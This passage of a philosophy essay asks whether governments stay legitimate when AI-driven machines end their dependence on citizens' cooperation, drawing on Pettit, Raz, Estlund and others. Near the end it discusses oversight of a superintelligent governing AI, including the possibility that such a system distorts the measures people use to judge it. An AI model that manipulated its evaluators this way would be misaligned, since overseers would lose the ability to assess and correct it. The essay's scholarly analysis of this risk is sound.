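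Simmons still objects that receiving a benefit is different from accepting it. A household behind the wall can refuse its protection only by moving away. He thinks people can take on a duty of this kind if they think the benefit is worth what they must contribute and know that other people's cooperation provides it. But citizens of modern states tend to think they buy order and defence from the government with their taxes. He also suspects that Klosko's theory is really about a natural duty to help provide essential goods. His doubts apply more strongly to a state of 60 million people than to the village, where each household can watch the others digging.

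### What remains when machines maintain the wall

If machines take over 600 of the 1,000 days, each household's fair share of the remaining 400 is four days. If they take over all 1,000, the fair share is zero, and a household that stays at home is no longer taking advantage of anyone, since nobody else is working either. Each household still owes its part of the bill if the village pays for the machines, but it owes nothing towards the wall if the ruler pays for everything with income from his own mines.

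They may still have a duty to obey other laws. Hart's principle covers restrictions on liberty as well as contributions of labour. Suppose the law forbids taking sand from the dunes in front of the wall. Ninety-nine households obey, and the hundredth digs up sand and sells it. That is unfair to the others, even though none of them has worked on the wall for years. Much ordinary law, including rules against theft, pollution and dangerous driving, also requires people to hold back for one another's benefit, and machines that only take over people's work do not change that.

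Other machines could also end these duties. If they replaced any missing sand at once and at no cost, the villagers would no longer protect one another by leaving the sand alone. A ban with no other purpose would then be pointless, and fair play would not require anyone to obey it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrick Durning distinguishes people who obey because the law tells them to from people who merely comply, and doubts that a benefit creates a duty of fair play if mere compliance would have produced it just as well. If armed machines guarded the dunes, and the 99 households left the sand alone only because the machines would shoot them, it is doubtful that they would be making a sacrifice for their neighbours. A ruler who relied entirely on such machines might therefore weaken one of his subjects' moral reasons for obeying him.

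### The natural duty to support just institutions

Rawls came to think that fair play binds relatively few citizens. In *A Theory of Justice* he relied instead on a natural duty "to support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us". People have this duty because they are moral agents, whether or not they have consented to the institutions, benefited from them or done any work for them. The duty would therefore not end if machines took over the work on the sea wall.

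Later philosophers have explained why such a duty would require obedience to law. People who sincerely try to be just still disagree about what justice requires. If each acted on his own judgment, some would impose their views on others, so they need common rules. Machines would not remove this disagreement. Even if they could build the wall anywhere, the villagers would still have to decide whose fields to leave outside it.

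The duty applies only to just institutions, and many of its defenders set a high standard for justice. Thomas Christiano thinks the law must come from democratic institutions that publicly treat people as equals. Anna Stilz requires that everyone whom the law coerces have a voice in making it. A ruler who decided everything alone would fail both tests, whether or not he needed anyone's labour, while an elected council could pass them even if it owned machines that replaced that labour.

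Machines could more easily undermine Christopher Wellman's version. He bases the duty to obey on a duty to rescue others from serious danger when we can do so without much sacrifice, and thinks that people can secure peace and protect basic rights only if they generally comply with one set of rules. Like Hume's reason for allegiance, Wellman's would no longer hold if machines could keep everyone safe whatever people did.

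Simmons argues that the natural duty is too easy for a conqueror to exploit. If one liberal democracy annexed another by force and gave the annexed people full rights of citizenship, the natural duty would immediately require them to obey their conquerors. He thinks this is absurd, which fits his view that a state's legitimacy depends on its history with the people it rules.

### What the ruler gains

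Under the principle of fair play, the households owe their work to one another. The ruler may organise the rota, and perhaps punish shirkers, but he does so on behalf of the other households. Once the machines do the digging, the households no longer owe it to one another, so he has nothing to collect for them. Supplying the wall himself does not entitle him to make each household spend its 10 days working on his palace. That would be a clearer case of what Nozick objected to than his own example of the entertainment system, which the neighbours at least took turns running.

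The households may owe the ruler gratitude. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates suggests that he should obey the laws of Athens partly because he owes them his upbringing and education. But gratitude does not usually give a benefactor the right to decide how people repay him, let alone a general right to command them.

Losing mutual need can therefore weaken a subject's duty to obey without giving the ruler any new right to be obeyed. Even the theories that free the ruler from duties of justice do not give him that right. If justice does not apply between Hume's creatures and their masters, it cannot require the creatures to submit. Gauthier's theory gives people no reason to keep to an arrangement from which they gain nothing. Hobbes would leave an irresistible ruler at liberty to rule as he pleased, but would also leave anyone who had promised him nothing at liberty to resist. On any of these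 theories, an islander who had promised the ruler nothing could slip past the machines and row away without doing him an injustice.

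## Whether legitimate rule requires that the governed be able to refuse

On Locke's view, the ruler whom all 1,000 islanders freely authorised keeps his right to rule after he buys the machines. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that rule is legitimate only if the people share control over it and their control doesn't depend on the ruler's goodwill. On this theory, the islanders' ruler could lose his right to rule by buying the machines, even if he went on governing exactly as before. If Pettit is right, AI could make a government illegitimate just by making it too strong for its people to stop.

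### Pettit's control theory

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to defenders of the ancient Roman republic and understands freedom as the absence of a master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. At election time the employer lets her say what she likes, but she still needs the employer's permission to speak. Pettit calls this domination, the power to interfere at will in someone's choices, whether or not one uses it. The seventeenth-century republican Algernon Sidney wrote that a man who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is still a slave.

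In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit applies this idea to the state. A benevolent despot might give people excellent laws, but only for as long as he wished. A virtuous despot would be more reliable than a merely kind one, but power could still corrupt him. Consent does not solve the problem. In ancient Rome, a foreigner might agree to become a slave in order to be taken to live in the city, but he would still have a master. Likewise, in Pettit's view, the islanders' unanimous agreement would not make their ruler legitimate if it left them at his mercy.

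A ruler would be legitimate if the people he governs controlled him. Suppose you are spending too much on impulsive weekends abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell her to return it only at a week's notice. When she refuses to hand it over one Friday, she interferes with your plans but does not dominate you, because she is acting on your terms. Citizens cannot each set their own terms for the state, but Pettit thinks they can share equally in setting them. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) says their influence must be individualised (each person has a share in it), unconditioned (it does not depend on anyone's willingness to go along with it) and efficacious (it directs what the government does).

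Pettit tests whether people have enough control over government by asking how they could reasonably regard a decision that goes against them. If a planning decision lowers the value of your house, you can put it down to bad luck if you had as much influence as anyone else over how the government makes such decisions, but you have reason to resent it if officials could have decided however they liked.

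Pettit calls a state legitimate when the way it uses its power is morally justified. He thinks the duty to obey the law comes from the fairness of the laws, not from the state's legitimacy. If a state is legitimate, citizens who oppose its laws must do so within the system. They may vote, sue, demonstrate, or openly break a law and accept the punishment, but they may not try to overthrow the state.

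### Why people must be ready to resist

A government that holds elections only because it chooses to could stop holding them, so its voters have influence only by its permission. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) therefore describes popular control as having two levels. Normally people control a government by campaigning, voting and going to court. If it stops respecting democracy, they must be able to resist it, and the prospect of their resistance should discourage it from trying. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), a critique of Pettit, notes that this resistance can go as far as revolution.

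People must be ready to resist, even if they seldom have to. Lovett and Pettit say that everyone must know, and know that others know, that anyone who protests against an abuse can expect many others to support her. Hume's usurper stayed in power because his subjects lacked this assurance. People lack it where the authorities intimidate them, or where citizens care too little about politics to support one another.

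Simpson argues that Pettit's theory is self-defeating. If the people can control the government merely because they could join forces against it, then any group of people can dominate an individual merely because they could join forces against him. He imagines three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two could together. Simpson says that even if all three are benevolent, the slave depends on their staying that way. Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position, so either the state dominates us or our neighbours do. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue, which Pettit will not allow.

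Lovett and Pettit reply that people do not always have the power to do what they could do by joining forces. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two people living nearby could successfully attack her together. Two neighbours who wanted to attack her would still have to discover that they shared this aim and agree on a plan, and asking the wrong person would be a serious risk. Ingham and Lovett (2019) state the condition more exactly in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, where they argue that a group has the power to do something only if its members would coordinate if they all cared enough about doing it.

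This is a good reply, but it implies that popular control is easier to lose. If the people have power over a government because they would in fact manage to act together, a ruler can take that power away by keeping them from learning what one another think, without abolishing elections or changing any law.

### If resistance became futile

Surveillance could stop the islanders from joining forces. Armed machines could also make joining forces useless, since even 1,000 people who trusted one another completely might lose to them. In either case, the ruler would no longer have to fear the islanders' resistance.

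In Ingham and Lovett's model, someone able to interfere does so if he values the result more than what he would lose. Suppose the island's ruler would lose 100 on some scale by ignoring a lost election, because his 60 guards would walk out. Only a ruler who valued staying in office at more than 100 would try it. If machines reduced the loss to 5, almost any ambitious politician would be tempted. Ingham and Lovett think a power is sufficiently constrained if the only people who would use it have preferences so strange that we can reasonably ignore them, such as a willingness to serve a long prison sentence in order to hold a housemate captive. Wanting to stay in office is an ordinary preference, so by this standard a ruler with such machines would not be sufficiently constrained.

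Pettit's standard stays the same when the machines arrive. If the ruler met it before, he no longer does, though he has broken no promise and harmed nobody. The islanders may not realise that anything has changed. Pettit says that people can be under someone's power without knowing it, and can discover afterwards that they were less free than they thought. He adds that the person with the power must know about it, since nobody can use at will a power he does not know he has. A prime minister who wrongly believed that her machines would obey the courts rather than her would therefore not yet dominate anyone.

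A government could lose legitimacy by buying such machines, just as the worker's position would change if a new law let her employer fire her for her opinions, even if the employer never intended to. Pettit thinks legitimacy comes in degrees and that existing democracies only partly meet his standard. The purchase might therefore make a government less legitimate rather than wholly illegitimate.

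The change would also affect what the islanders are morally permitted to do. Pettit thinks people may seek to replace an illegitimate regime if the harm from doing so is acceptable. The machines would therefore remove a moral objection to revolution while making it hopeless. In Locke's theory, people can also keep a right to resist after losing the means to use it. But Locke requires that the ruler first break the trust placed in him, whereas Pettit's theory requires only that he become unstoppable.

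### Agreeing with someone who could ignore a refusal

Pettit does not base legitimacy on consent, but the machines raise a similar doubt for people who do. Suppose that every year the ruler asks the islanders, in private and with no penalty for saying no, whether he should stay in office, and promises to leave if most say no. Their agreement is not obviously valid if he could ignore a refusal without suffering for it.

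A ruler's power over people does not automatically invalidate their consent. A strong young hiker might ask a frail old man, miles from anyone else, whether she may sleep in his barn. He could not keep her out. But if he knows she would walk on if he refused, his yes gives her permission just as anyone else's would. If he says yes only because he expects her to go in anyway, it is doubtful that he has given her permission, even though she never threatened him.

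The islanders' agreement can therefore authorise the ruler if he would respect a refusal and they have good reason to believe that he would. When he needed 360 of them, they had good reason, because he might have lost his position if he ignored them. Now they would have to rely on his character and record. Even an honest ruler might find it hard to obtain valid consent, because the islanders could not be sure that he was honest.

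Suppose instead that the ruler secretly intends to stay whatever the islanders say. Some of them like him and would vote for him anyway. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke describes a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. The man stays willingly, although he could not have left. The ruler's supporters likewise say yes willingly, although saying no would have changed nothing. On Simmons's account, their agreement might give him a right to rule them, unless his deception invalidates it, but it would not give him a right to rule anyone who said no.

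Governments already use AI in ways most people have never had a chance to refuse. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) compare this practice with the standards of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick. They ask whether authority follows proper procedures, whether it meets moral standards, and whether the people under it recognize it and have consented to it expressly, tacitly or hypothetically. In one of their examples, software assigned immigrants risk scores that helped keep them out of a country, and the immigrants had no real opportunity to understand or challenge the decision. Locke's requirement that governments rule by settled, published laws counts against such software, as does Rousseau's requirement that people make the laws they obey.

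Chung and Schiff conclude that current practice falls short by the standards of all five thinkers. They recommend a hybrid standard that combines accountability, rights, participation, fairness and freedom from coercion. These aims are sensible but can conflict. For instance, Rawls would tax the rich to benefit the worst off, and Nozick would object that this violates the rights of people who acquired their wealth fairly. Chung and Schiff also treat legitimacy partly as a matter of what citizens believe, so some of the shortfall they describe may be a lack of public confidence rather than a lack of any right to rule.

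The failures they identify occur under governments that still need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so a loss of that dependence cannot have caused them. More participation and transparency would help people refuse particular uses of AI. But a government that no longer needed its people could consult them thoroughly and then ignore what they said.

### Honouring a refusal and enforcing it

Two prime ministers could each lose an election and leave office for different reasons. One could have ordered her machines to keep her in power, but she honoured the voters' refusal even though nobody could have enforced it. The other gave that order, but the machines did not carry it out, and the country's institutions enforced the voters' refusal.

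Suppose a government that needs nobody's cooperation has held ten honest elections, lost four, and left office each time it lost. If consent is the standard, and elections are how people give and withdraw it, this government has a good claim to be legitimate, because it did everything the voters authorised and stopped when they told it to. Pettit would still object that the voters depended on its willingness to leave. He calls the subject of a benevolent dictator "a lucky slave", and would presumably say the voters were lucky in the same sense.

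Niko Kolodny, one of Pettit's main critics, thinks people have a claim not to be anyone's inferior, rather than a claim that nobody have power over them. For him, it can be enough that the powerful are firmly disposed not to use their power. Pettit observes that, on this account, a stronger party could presumably stop weaker people from being its inferiors just by refusing to use or endorse its power, but would still dominate them. A government that always left office when it lost an election, and saw itself as the voters' servant, might therefore satisfy Kolodny but not Pettit.

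Pettit's requirement seems too strict as a condition of having any right to rule. Every way of enforcing an election depends in the end on people's willingness to act. Guards must be willing to disobey an unlawful order, and citizens to take risks for one another. Simpson is right that people cannot escape this dependence altogether, but they can spread it so that their freedom does not depend on one person's character. On this view, a government that voters could not remove by force would still have a right to rule, but it would owe them better protection against its deciding to ignore an election result.

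Few rulers in history have given up power without any pressure. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the Roman republic's office of dictator, which gave one man full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost points out that dictators like him lived among people who expected them to step down and could punish them politically if they did not. A ruler with obedient machines would not face that pressure to resign.

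### Institutions in place of leverage

If the islanders can no longer withhold anything the ruler needs, they will need other ways to enforce a refusal. Pettit's list of institutions includes regular elections, limits on the influence of money, independent bodies to draw electoral districts and publish economic data, audits, and courts in which people can challenge the government. He insists that these institutions must be able to compel the government, because a committee that always ruled by principles everyone accepted would still dominate people if nothing forced it to rule that way.

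Courts are the most familiar safeguard. On republican premises, one reason to want judges to review legislation is that it gives a citizen a way to contest what the state does to her. Supporters of review therefore need not think that judges know best, a common complaint against them that Hickey examines in *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review*. But a judge cannot carry out a ruling alone. Ingham and Lovett remark that even a slaveholder's power depended on foremen, courts and officials who would enforce it, and the same is true of a court's power over a government. If all the island's machines obeyed the ruler, the court could not enforce a judgment against him.

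The islanders could deal with this by dividing command of the machines. Suppose the ruler, an elected council and a court each hold a key, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse the machines. The risk of misuse would be 10% if the ruler's key were enough, 2.8% if the machines needed any two keys, and 0.1% if they needed all three. However, these figures assume that the keyholders decide independently. If the ruler chose the judges and controlled the council, three keys would be hardly safer than one. Requiring all three would also let a single keyholder leave the island undefended during an invasion by refusing to use their key.

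Another possibility is to build AI systems that would refuse unlawful orders, whoever gave them. Pettit considers a state run by a robot with no will of its own, designed to do whatever citizens might wish, and dismisses the idea for two reasons. The first is that no robot could keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests changed. Progress in AI has since made that prediction much less secure. The second, which does not depend on what machines can do, is that unless people could decide whether to keep the robot, later generations would be subject to the will of those who installed it.

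The same is true of machines that merely guard the law. Whoever can retrain them or rewrite their instructions can decide which orders they will refuse. If only the ruler or the company that built them could do this, the islanders would still have a master. If nobody could, the islanders would be stuck with whatever their grandparents had thought lawful. For Pettit's purposes, the islanders would have to be able to change the laws the machines enforced and share control over maintaining and altering the machines. Machines that protected elections only because they had good values would not be enough, since the islanders would then depend on the machines' goodwill instead of the ruler's.

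Some of these safeguards make the ruler need people again. If the machines shut down unless the council renews their authorisation, he needs the council's agreement as he once needed the islanders' labour. This leverage is artificial, so it lasts only while nobody finds a way around it. But an elected council can give a potter and a guard an equal share of it, whereas the old leverage belonged mainly to people who happened to do essential work.

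### Raz on authority as a service

Raz's theory of authority supports the opposite conclusion, that people's inability to refuse does not matter in itself. On his "service conception", a person has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following her instructions than by relying on your own judgment. For example, the islanders all have reason not to exhaust the fish around the island. Suppose they keep within safe limits in three years out of ten when each decides how much to catch, and in nine out of ten when they follow the ruler's quotas. The ruler then has authority over fishing, regardless of whether they chose him, whether he needs them or whether they could stop him.

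Authority of this kind is limited, so a ruler who was excellent at managing fisheries would not gain a general right to command. It can vary from person to person, and a marine biologist who understood the fish better than the ruler might have no reason to defer to him. Raz also recognises that on some matters, perhaps including whom to marry, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well.

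Pettit would reply that this makes a benevolent despot legitimate. A defender of Raz could accept that conclusion for fishing quotas, where it is not very shocking. She could also say that people have reason to avoid living under anyone's unchecked power, and that a ruler who holds such power serves them badly in that respect even if his quotas protect the fish. They would then disagree about how much weight this reason has, since Raz would treat it as one reason among many and Pettit thinks no amount of benefit can outweigh it.

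The machines could also affect whether the ruler keeps providing the service. He may have set good quotas partly because he needed well-fed workers. He would lose his authority over fishing by later setting them to suit himself, even if the islanders could not make him change them.

### Estlund on refusals that do not count

In his theory of normative consent, Estlund questions whether people are always entitled to refuse authority. He imagines that after a plane crash, a flight attendant trying to help the injured tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says, and the passenger refuses. Estlund thinks that refusing is wrong and that this makes the refusal void, just as duress can make consent void. In his view, the passenger therefore has the same duty to obey her as if he had agreed.

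This is plausible in the crash, but perhaps only because the passenger already had a duty to help injured people and the attendant knows how he can do it. It is less plausible that a wrongful refusal always has the same effect as agreement. If you wrongly refuse to lend money to an old friend in desperate need, your friend still has no right to take it. So even if a wrongful refusal leaves someone with a duty to obey, we need a further argument to show that a ruler may force him to.

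Under Estlund's theory, the islanders' refusal has more force if the ruler's machines make their cooperation unnecessary. The ruler might use the theory to claim that his rule is so beneficial that it would be wrong to refuse it. But the passenger's refusal is wrong because the injured need his help. If robots could rescue everyone without him, he would do no wrong by declining to join in, as long as he kept out of their way, and the attendant would have no authority to make him carry stretchers. Similarly, if the ruler could keep the whole island safe and fed without the islanders' help, it would be harder to show that refusing to work for him was wrong.

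Estlund also denies that knowing best gives someone a right to rule, and he calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost illustrates the point with a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case. The court let judges consult a commercial program that predicted whether offenders would reoffend, even though its makers kept its workings secret. But the court required that judges be warned about the program's limitations, and it did not allow the program to determine the sentence. Even a much more accurate program would not have had the right to decide how long someone spent in prison.

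### When the AI itself governs

Rost applies these theories to a more extreme case, in which a superintelligent AI system has authority over a limited matter, such as checking that states comply with treaties. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job and that human institutions have a formal right to override it. The arrangement has to pass six tests: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, limited scope and resilience to failure.

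Rost compares a superintelligent system with a central bank. Legislators may not follow all of a central banker's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question her in public and replace her. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Rost argues that with a superintelligent system the checks would tend to fail together, because each relies on people's ability to evaluate what the system is doing. Raz's theory seems the most promising way to justify such a system, since people can judge an adviser by results without following its reasoning. But the system might influence the measures people used to judge it, and they might have no idea how things would have gone without it.

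Rost concludes that the arrangement fails four of the six tests for reasons that better technology alone would not remove. Better institutions might limit its scope and make it more resilient, for example by having several AI systems check one another. Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination would need new theory. Because Rost rejects any proposal that fails even one test, the verdict will not persuade someone who, like Raz, would not accept all six as requirements.

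The island's ruler is no cleverer than the islanders, who can understand what he is doing but may still be unable to stop him. With Rost's system, by contrast, people might have a reliable switch but be unable to tell when to use it. Dividing command of the machines would help with the ruler, but it would not help the keyholders understand a superintelligent system's plans.

People can still refuse something they cannot evaluate. A patient may turn down an operation even if she cannot follow the surgeon's reasons, and the surgeon then must not operate. If people could reliably switch Rost's system off, they would keep the power to refuse it, however little they understood. But they would not have control in Pettit's sense, which requires them to direct a government as well as stop it.
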